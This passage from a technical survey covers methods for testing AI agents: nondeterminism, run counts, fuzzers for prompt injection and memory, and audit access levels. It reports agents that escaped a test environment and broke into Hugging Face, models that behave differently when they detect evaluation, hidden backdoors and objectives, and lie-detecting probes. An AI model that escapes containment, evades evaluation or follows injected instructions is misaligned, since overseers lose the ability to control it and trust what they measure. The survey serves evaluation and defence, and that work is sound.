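Scripted steps are fast, exactly repeatable and free of model fees, but they don't show whether the model would have chosen them. Results vary again once the real model takes over. Scripts also work less well for fuzzing than for fixed tests, because an answer written for one request may make no sense after the fuzzer changes it. Kohl and colleagues report that their developers found the causes of failures more quickly, but the study didn't measure how many faults the method finds.

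### Why the same request leads to different runs

A language model writes one token (a short piece of text) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less probable token. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable one, so the same context should produce the same answer.

In practice, repeating a test with the same input often doesn't produce the same output. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this small difference can change which one the model picks. The order depends on the hardware and on which requests a server processes together, which varies with what other users are doing. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) also names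 load balancing, which spreads requests over different machines, as a cause. Slow tools and changing web pages add more variation.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much agents' results vary between identical runs. The study tested three models with two agent programs and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on 500 programming tasks. Within each combination, the share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst runs. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce this spread.

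Setting the temperature to 0 only delayed the differences between repeated runs. With DeepSWE-preview, two runs of the same task typically first differed at the fifth token at the normal setting and at the 56th at temperature 0, still in the first 1% of the run. In one pair of runs with another model, the first 93 tokens of the answer were identical. Then one run searched a single file and the other searched a whole folder. The first run put its new code in the wrong place and failed, and the second solved the task.

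Temperature 0 also changed the agent's performance. With one agent program, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its normal setting but only 20.4% at temperature 0. A tester who uses temperature 0 to get repeatable runs may therefore be testing a worse agent than the one people use, and the runs may still differ.

Some models are more consistent than others. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same outcome in all three runs on 93% of tasks, compared with 78% to 79% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-3.2. Three runs often miss rare failures, though, because a task that succeeds 95% of the time has an 86% chance of succeeding in all three. *ARIA* (2026), which uses an agent to test car infotainment systems, ran six tests five times each. In 25 of the 30 runs, the result matched the most common one for that test. Most of the variation came from runs that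 ended in an error before reaching a verdict.

This randomness isn't inevitable. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) ran a diffusion language model, which works differently from the models above, ten times with identical settings and got the same results every time. Researchers are also working on ways to make ordinary models repeatable, and *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) lists two, LLM-42 and CoRun. These methods help testers who run the model themselves, but testers who use a commercial model depend on the provider to adopt them.

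### How many runs a rare failure takes

SyzTrust takes 6.29 seconds per test, so it can run about 27,500 tests in 48 hours. A campaign in *VeriGrey* has at most 100 agent runs. At Bhardwaj's prices, 27,500 agent runs would cost about $820 for short tasks and up to $412,500 for complex ones with a leading model.

With only 100 runs, a tester has to choose between trying many inputs once and trying a few inputs many times. If an input causes a failure with probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing the failure at least once in *n* independent runs is:

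1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a failure with a 2% chance per run, 100 runs give 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

| Chance of failure per run | Chance of seeing it in 10 runs | Chance of seeing it in 100 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 299 |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | 149 |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 5 |

If 100 runs produce no failure, the true failure rate may still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. This is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ equals 5%. At that rate, an agent that handles 10,000 bookings a month could get about 300 wrong.

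These calculations assume 100 runs of the same input. VeriGrey's 100 runs use many different planted texts, so a campaign without a success provides much less evidence about any one text. The runs must also be independent. If the first run leaves a misleading note in the agent's memory, all the later ones may fail because of that note.

### AgentAssay's verdict over several runs

Huo and colleagues compare agent tests to flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on unchanged software. Developers usually try to fix flaky tests, but Bhardwaj's system, AgentAssay, allows for the variation and estimates how often the agent passes.

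The tester chooses the lowest acceptable pass rate and runs the same test *n* times. If a share *p* of the runs pass, AgentAssay calculates a range of plausible values for the true pass rate, known as the Wilson interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 95% confidence, *z* is 1.96. The test passes if the whole interval is at or above the acceptable rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive.

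Suppose the acceptable rate is 85% and the agent passes 90% of its runs. After 50 runs, the interval starts at about 79%, so the verdict is inconclusive. After 100 runs, it starts at about 83%, which is still too low. After 200 runs, it starts just above 85%, and the test passes.

AgentAssay can reduce the number of runs with a sequential test, which updates a running total after each run and stops when the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the tester wants to know whether the pass rate is still 90% or has fallen to 80%. Each pass adds ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.12, to the total, and each failure adds ln(0.2/0.1), or +0.69. If the tester accepts a 5% risk of failing a good agent and a 10% risk of passing a bad one, the agent passes when the total falls to −2.25 and fails when it rises to +2.89. An agent that never fails passes after 20 runs, and one that fails every time is rejected after five.

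Bhardwaj's formulas give an average of about 54 runs for this test at either pass rate, compared with 190 for a test of fixed length. The paper's worked example gives 34 to 52 runs for this test and 109 for the fixed-length one, but these numbers don't follow from its formulas.

In Bhardwaj's experiments, the sequential test stopped after 22 runs on average instead of 100. The agents passed every run, so the experiments show how quickly the test accepts an agent that never fails, but not whether it can detect a decline. AgentAssay also compares summaries of the traces, such as their length and pattern of steps. Bhardwaj reports that this method detected 86% of changes in behaviour that the pass rate didn't show, though such changes may be harmless.

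If a model judges the runs, its mistakes become part of the measured pass rate, because AgentAssay treats the agent and the judge as one random process. Fifty tests of good agents, each with a 5% risk of a wrong verdict, would produce two or three false alarms on average. AgentAssay corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence, starting with a limit of 0.1% for the clearest of 50 results. A fuzzer with thousands of inputs would need even stronger evidence, and so more runs of each input.

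### New behaviour that appears by chance

Suppose the booking agent takes its usual route for a certain request 80% of the time, and one of many rare routes otherwise. If a tester runs this request 100 times without changing it, about 20 runs will take a rare route, and most of those may look new. A fuzzer would attribute such behaviour to its mutations, even though the original request could also have produced it.

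Longer sequences make this more likely. If an agent makes its usual choice 95% of the time at each of ten steps, it follows its usual sequence in only about 60% of runs. Recording exact arguments as well as tool names makes it even more likely that something new will appear by chance.

VeriGrey saves a planted text if a single run produces a new sequence of tool calls, and its published algorithm doesn't repeat the run to check the result. It can therefore discard a useful text or save one whose result was a fluke. If a text makes the agent take a useful step in 10% of runs, a single run will miss it 90% of the time. Even if VeriGrey saves the text and makes three new versions, there is only a 27% chance that at least one of them repeats the step, unless the changes make the step more likely.

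Chance affects the final verdict less. An agent that carries out a planted task even once has a real weakness, because an attacker can also try repeatedly.

Chance also affects comparisons between fuzzers. Resetting the chip doesn't remove the randomness in how SyzTrust chooses tests, so Wang and colleagues repeated each 48-hour comparison ten times. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, it takes 36 runs of a whole benchmark to detect a difference of one percentage point and nine to detect two points, but a single run can be enough for ten points. VeriGrey lost 11.1 points without feedback, so one run per campaign was probably enough to detect the difference, although Bjarnason and colleagues studied programming tasks and used a different score.

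## What can be tested when only the outputs are visible

Most of the agent fuzzers described so far need the source code of the agent program or a log of its tool calls. Someone testing a finished product from outside may have neither. Agents have no equivalent of SyzTrust's debug probe, so the tester depends on what the company chooses to show.

### Five levels of access

Two recent studies work with very little access to their targets. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents U-Fuzz, a fuzzer for agents' persistent memory that can work from replies alone. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents MCPSEC, which reads only the descriptions of the target's tools and never contacts the target. The table lists them with methods from earlier sections.

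| What the tester can see | Methods | What they can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations | Neuron coverage, LeCov | Activity inside the model |
| Source code of the agent program or its tools | AgentFuzz, ChainFuzzer, VIPER-MCP | Which code can run, and whether data can reach a dangerous function |
| Tool calls and their results | VeriGrey, AgentPex | The order and arguments of calls |
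| Replies only | U-Fuzz with its target's memory searches hidden | Whether the answer is right |
| Tool descriptions only | MCPSEC | What might go wrong |

ToFu can also work from replies when it can't see inside a tool, though it calls the tool directly and doesn't involve a model.

Having one kind of access doesn't guarantee the kinds below it. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, for example, but that doesn't give them the logs of a product built on it.

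The usual labels for access don't help much here, because papers define "grey-box" differently. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it means access to a deployed system's prompts, logs and tool-call traces, but not the model's weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses it for partial access to the model itself, such as its output token probabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts logs and source code in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. An evaluator whose contract promises grey-box access could therefore get token probabilities but not the tool calls that VeriGrey needs.

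### What developers, evaluators and users see

A company that trains its own model can see the weights, the training data and everything the model does. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, a company that builds an agent around someone else's model typically has the prompts, the logs, the document stores the agent searches and the tool call records.

Charnock and colleagues report that many contracted evaluators can only query the model and read its outputs, sometimes including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Evaluators also tend to get days rather than weeks for testing. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

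Evaluators can log the tool calls of an agent they build around the model, but that agent may behave differently from the company's product, which has its own instructions and tools. Charnock and colleagues therefore treat information about the product as a separate part of access. At the lowest of their three levels, the company reveals the system prompt and the agent's permissions. The middle level adds details such as the tool configuration, and the highest adds the design of the agent program.

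Outside investigators may get little access even after a serious incident. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation, by the evaluation organisation METR. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, working on seven questions agreed in advance. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers couldn't query the main model involved, so they couldn't test whether it would still do the same thing if a request changed slightly.

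Ordinary users have access only to the finished product. Its safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do, and request limits may leave a tester with too few runs for a reliable result. Users see more when an agent works on their own computer. For example, they can check which files a coding agent such as Gemini CLI changed.

### U-Fuzz with memory searches visible

Persistent memory is a good test of what outside access can reveal because it is state that users normally can't see. Suppose the restaurant booking agent has saved a note that a user prefers lunch, and the user later says they prefer dinner. Some memory systems keep both notes. When the user next asks for a table, the system retrieves the notes that seem most relevant and gives them to the model. If the old note comes first, the agent may book lunch even though the newer note was also in its memory.

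U-Fuzz looks for failures like this one. Each seed consists of a saved memory and a question, and U-Fuzz changes one of them at a time:

- **The question.** U-Fuzz rewords it, asks about something else in the memory, or asks about something the memory doesn't contain.
- **The memory.** U-Fuzz updates the relevant fact, deletes it, or changes something unrelated.

Each change has an expected result, which serves as the oracle. A reworded question should get the same answer as the original, and a question about a deleted fact should get no answer. U-Fuzz runs the two versions on separate copies of the memory so that one can't affect the other.

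When U-Fuzz has access to the search results, it saves a test as a new seed if the search returns a new ranking of notes or a note that no earlier test in that round reached. It prioritizes rewordings that change the ranking most. It doesn't use failures to choose seeds.

Meng and colleagues tried U-Fuzz on four memory systems with questions from two benchmarks of long conversations. The table shows how many different failures each fuzzer found on the LoCoMo benchmark in 8,000 runs, averaged over three repeats.

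| How the fuzzer chooses tests | Mem0 | A-Mem | Graphiti | MemOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 12.7 | 21.7 | 18.7 | 15.0 |
| A language model writes and picks them | 22.0 | 29.7 | 27.3 | 26.0 |
| A language model predicts which will fail | 23.3 | 35.7 | 23.3 | 25.3 |
| Favours tests that reach new notes | 27.7 | 31.3 | 30.3 | 30.0 |
| U-Fuzz | 45.3 | 73.3 | 62.0 | 53.7 |

On the other benchmark, with 4,000 runs, U-Fuzz found between 40.3 and 66.3 failures per system. The best alternative found between 26.0 and 39.3.

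On Graphiti, U-Fuzz found twice as many failures as the fuzzer that favours new notes, though it reached about the same share of the notes (46% against 47%). Reaching more of the memory therefore doesn't explain the difference. A search can return a note for one question but miss it when the question is reworded, so reaching a note once is a weak test.

Meng and colleagues also tested a version that changes only the questions, which is closer to what an ordinary user can do. On LoCoMo, it found 64% to 78% as many failures as the full version. It did worst on Graphiti, which stores facts as a network, so updates and deletions can change the route a search takes.

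### U-Fuzz with memory searches hidden

In a separate experiment, U-Fuzz received only the final replies, not the search results. The experiment used Mem0 and Graphiti, each with GPT-5.5 and with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and allowed 2,000 runs.

U-Fuzz now needed another way to recognise new behaviour. It converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and saved the test if the reply was unlike any earlier group of replies. This signal is probably much weaker, because U-Fuzz might group together replies with very similar wording, such as "Your table is booked for lunch" and "Your table is booked for dinner".

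U-Fuzz still found more failures than random testing or an unguided language model in all four combinations, though the paper gives these counts only in a chart. It has no run with visible searches under the same conditions, so the experiment shows that testing from replies works, but not how many failures it misses.

The clearest loss was in diagnosing failures. If the booking agent chooses lunch, the search may have returned the old note, or it may have returned the new one and the model didn't use it. A developer would fix the search in the first case and the model's instructions in the second. U-Fuzz needs the search results to tell these cases apart because the reply is the same in both.

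Some failures also can't be detected at all from the replies alone. When searches are visible, U-Fuzz reports a failure if a search still returns a deleted note, even if the model doesn't mention the note in its reply. A user who asked the agent to forget something would probably want to know that the model still receives it.

The experiment hid information from U-Fuzz, but the fuzzer could still restore saved memories, change them and confirm the change through an independent route such as an operation log. It also had the correct answers. A customer testing a finished product may have none of this access. The experiment also tested answers to questions rather than tool calls.

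### Recovering states by asking questions

U-Fuzz groups replies without trying to work out the target's states. Automata learning uses the target's behaviour alone to build a state machine, which is a list of states and the steps between them. In active learning, the learner chooses which sequences to try. The classic method is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987.

For example, suppose a tester of the cipher operation from the first section can see whether the trusted OS accepts each call, but can't read the OS's memory. For each row, the tester starts a new operation, makes the calls in the first column, and then tries one more.

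| Calls so far | Then initialise | Then update |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rejected | Rejected |
| Set key | Accepted | Rejected |
| Set key, initialise | Accepted | Accepted |

The three rows have different patterns of replies, so there must be at least three states. These states match those in the specification: no key, key set, and key set and initialised. SyzTrust reads such states from memory, whereas this method needs only the replies to six tests.

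The learner then builds a state machine that fits the answers and looks for a sequence on which the machine is wrong. L* assumes that someone can check the whole machine and supply such a sequence. No real target can do that, so testers try many extra sequences instead and may miss a state that only an unusually long sequence can reach.

The number of tests L* can need grows quickly, on the order of *k* × *m* × *n*², where *k* is the number of possible calls, *m* is the number of calls in the longest correcting sequence and *n* is the number of states. For ten tools, 20 states and sequences of 20 calls, that is about 80,000 tests, which would take about six days at SyzTrust's speed. At the prices Bhardwaj gives for agent runs, they would cost about $2,400 for simple runs, and $400,000 to $1.2 million for complex runs with a leading model.

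L* also assumes that the same sequence always gets the same answer. When an agent's answer varies by chance, L* treats the variation as a real difference and may add a false state. If each accept-or-reject answer had a 5% chance of being wrong, running each of the 80,000 tests five times and taking the majority answer would take 400,000 runs and still leave about 90 wrong answers.

Active learning requires a learner that can choose the exact calls, so it seems better suited to an agent's tools than to the agent as a whole.

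### Learning from recorded runs

Researchers working on agents in 2026 have mostly learned from existing runs. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automata from Agent Traces* that L* needs answers that recorded traces can't provide. A trace shows what an agent did but not what it would never do, and in general no method can recover a system's exact rules from such examples alone.

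They therefore define the state simply as the kind of action the agent took last. If one run of the booking agent goes "search, change, reply" and another goes "search, search, reply", the state machine has four states: start, search, change and reply. It also accepts "search, search, change, reply", which is in neither run, so it can handle new runs. But it is in the same state after every search, whether the search found one booking, several or none.

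Cho and colleagues applied the method to 12 public datasets. The machines had between 7 and 43 states and could follow at least 99.7% of the steps in new runs. On the eight datasets where the researchers tested altered runs, the machines rejected at least 99.9% of runs with shuffled steps, but only between 61% and 98% of runs with a single step missing. This weakness is significant because skipping a required check is a common way for an agent to fail.

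Whether a run fits the machine also barely predicts whether it succeeds. To predict failure, the researchers added information such as how unusual each step was and how often errors occurred in each state. On customer-service tasks for a telecoms company, their predictor ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one 94% of the time. On tasks from SWE-agent, a coding agent, it did so 80% of the time. A simpler monitor meant to stop bad SWE-agent runs early had an F1 score, which accounts for both missed failures and false alarms, of 0.904. But 84.3% of those runs failed, so a monitor that flagged every run would have scored 0.914.

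The paper also gives a formula for how many traces are enough. If the machine should have *r* transitions, each appearing in a run with probability of at least *p*, the chance of missing any of them is at most *δ* after this many independent runs:

*N* = (1/*p*) × ln(*r*/*δ*)

SWE-agent has 51 transitions. With a *p* of 1% and a 5% chance of missing at least one of them, the formula gives 693 runs, whereas VeriGrey's campaigns had at most 100.

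*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) defines states by what tends to happen next. A language model first sorts the agent's actions and the replies it receives into broad categories. The Alergia algorithm then arranges the runs in a tree, merges points with similar continuations and calculates how likely each next step is. It can therefore separate two searches that usually lead to different outcomes, if the runs contain enough examples. The team used 20 runs per task, so a step with a 5% chance of appearing in any one run would be missing from all 20 about 36% of the time.

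Both methods need a record of what the agent did between the request and the reply. For agents that operate a graphical interface, a recording of the screen may be enough. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (Sharma, Mittal and Hu, 2026) takes screenshots from two to ten successful runs and finds the screens that every successful path includes. A new run passes if it contains those screens in the right order, whatever else appears between them. A loading page that appears in only some of the successful runs is therefore optional.

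After learning from three runs, the system classified 25 others correctly, while the agent's own reports of success or failure were right 82.2% of the time. All the runs came from one artificial scenario, in which the product fault was a missing extension. The system was less accurate at explaining failures, correctly attributing them to the product in eight of 11 cases and to the agent in one of three. Three runs are also very few to learn from. An optional step that appears in 80% of correct runs has a 51% chance of appearing in all three, in which case the system would wrongly require it.

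### Testing from tool descriptions

Sometimes a tester can't run the target. Zhang and colleagues examined 18,770 servers in the official MCP registry and found that 3,007 (16.0%) offered a remote service without a public package or source code, and that 1,210 (6.4%) required a credential before a user could connect. Even when a tester can connect, a live test for indirect prompt injection may mean planting text where other people's agents could read it.

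MCPSEC looks for this kind of vulnerability using only each tool's name, description and input schema. For example, a tool that fetches restaurant reviews must return text written by strangers, however its developers built it, while one that returns only the number of free tables cannot return hidden instructions. MCPSEC uses a language model to list the ways outside text could pass through a tool to the agent. The model then assesses how much of the text would reach the agent, who could write it, whether the tool can return free text and whether the server is likely to filter it.

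To check the results, the researchers chose 20 open-source servers and hid their code from MCPSEC. They confirmed vulnerabilities in 95 of 177 tools through controlled tests. They also gave the same descriptions to a simpler system, a language model that could revise its own answer.

| System | Tools flagged | Confirmed as vulnerable | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCPSEC | 143 | 94 | 49 |
| Simpler system | 98 | 81 | 17 |

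MCPSEC missed one confirmed vulnerability, which gives it a detection rate of 98.9%. But it flagged 81% of all the tools, and a system that flagged every tool would have missed none. It flagged 45 more tools than the simpler system, and 13 of those were confirmed cases. The other 32 may be false alarms or real problems. The researchers couldn't test some tools safely or without paid access, so they don't count unconfirmed tools as safe.

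MCPSEC described how an attack might work for each tool it flagged. People who read the source code judged 35 of the 143 attack descriptions (24.5%) implausible and another three only partly plausible. In most of these cases, the tool returned only identifiers, counts or status codes, or changed the text too much for instructions to survive. Deliberate filtering was rare. An MCP tool description usually covers what the tool does and what it accepts, but contains little detail about the form of its output.

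Even a confirmed case shows only that an outsider's text can reach the model, not that the model will follow instructions in it. MCPSEC also examines each tool separately, so it can't find problems that depend on several calls or on something saved in memory. It costs an average of $1.65 per server, so it could still help a tester decide which tools to examine first.

### When the model changes between tests

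A fuzzing campaign relies on the target staying the same. A trusted OS on a development board changes only when the tester installs a new version. The provider of a hosted agent can replace the model or edit its instructions while the campaign is running.

Charnock and colleagues describe this problem in pre-release evaluations. They support longer testing periods, but warn that a model may change so much in 20 business days that the evaluators' version no longer represents the one customers get. They also argue that evaluators need continued access to older versions, or nobody can repeat their experiments.

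A model update can make a fuzzer's saved seeds less useful, since a request that led the old model into a rare state may not do the same with the new one. A tester who sees only replies may not notice the change. If a failure stops appearing, the provider may have fixed it, it may be rarer in the new model, or the tester may have missed it by chance.

A state model learned from traces may partly survive a change of model. Cho and colleagues compared four language models on the same customer-service tasks with the same tools. The models shared most of their common steps, probably because the tools and instructions limited what an agent could sensibly do. Failure predictors transferred less well. They scored 0.877 when trained and tested on the same model and 0.786 when tested on a different one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers also report that one state machine fitted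 all four models perfectly, but they had built it from all four models' traces, so this is little evidence that it would fit a new model.

### When a model recognises a test

A trusted OS normally runs the same code for a fuzzer as for any other caller, but a language model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Charnock and colleagues cite this concern from Apollo, an outside evaluator of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests, possibly in part because it detected that it was being evaluated. Charnock and colleagues suggest that full reports and transcripts from a company's own tests could help evaluators tell whether this kind of detection affected the results.

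More runs don't correct this error. Suppose the booking agent skips a required confirmation in 10% of ordinary conversations but never when it detects a test, and it detects 80% of tests. The tester will see the failure in about 2% of runs. Ten thousand runs would measure that 2% precisely, but the rate in ordinary conversations would still be 10%.

A model's ability to recognise tests interferes less with a search for individual failures. If recognition lowers the failure rate from 10% to 2% per run, a tester needs about five times as many runs for the same chance of seeing the failure once, but no number of runs would be enough if the model recognised every test.

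Some fuzzers probably produce tests that a model can easily recognise. ChainFuzzer's requests spell out every step, which few customers would do, and AgentDojo's tasks are public, so a model may have seen them in training. U-Fuzz sometimes asks about invented projects so that the model can't answer from general knowledge. Meng and colleagues didn't check whether the models treated such questions as tests.

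### Whether black-box access is enough for an audit

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defends the claim in its title, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, which Casper co-wrote, develops the argument. Evaluators can't try every possible input, or even most of them, so their results depend heavily on which ones they think of. Black-box methods have also been unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. A tester who can read or change a model's internal activity has more ways to look for them.

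Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game that supports this view. A team with access to a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. One game with one model is limited evidence, but the black-box team had to work without a list of right answers to check against, which U-Fuzz's experiment had.

Companies may refuse deeper access because it could expose trade secrets or make the model easier to steal, and because supervising evaluators takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks, for example by letting evaluators inspect activations through an interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers.

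In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues added a different reply, that an auditor may be able to make up for limited access with more data or computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, for three audit tasks. They varied each probe's size, its number of queries and how much of the audited model it could see.

| Audit task | Effect of seeing inside the model | Effect of more data |
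|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | Reduced the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes |
| Detect a developer who reports the model's answer to a different input | Essential: with final predictions alone, probes did no better than guessing | None without inside access; some with it |
| Detect a language model's lies | One layer of activations raised the score by 0.13 on average | Raised the score by 0.17 without activations and 0.06 with them |

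The difference between two groups is a property of the model's outputs, so collecting more outputs improves the estimate. A dishonest developer can choose a believable output, but the activity that should have produced it is harder to fake.

Lie detection scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. Probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 examples and no activations. Given activations from one layer, they scored 0.92 with 100 examples and 0.98 with 3,000. Adding more layers improved the scores by almost nothing on average.

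Access to the model's internals was much less useful for detecting unfamiliar lies. With all the data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie the probes were trained on to 0.67 on other kinds. For one kind, adding activations made the probes worse, perhaps because they had learned details specific to the training examples. An auditor with full access could still miss a form of deception that nobody had anticipated.

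The experiment is a limited guide to agents. Two of the tasks used very small classifiers with five inputs each. The third used language models with up to 72 billion parameters, but it covered single replies on a benchmark rather than long runs with tools.

Both sides of the dispute also focus on access to the model, but many agent failures occur in the steps between the request and the reply. A tool trace records those steps without revealing any weights, although it may contain customers' data or confidential instructions. Goyal and colleagues suggest adding deployment logs to later comparisons, but their own levels of access go from the model's text and token probabilities to its activations, with no level for logs in between. The closest published measure of the value of tool traces is still VeriGrey's comparison of testing with and without feedback from tool calls.
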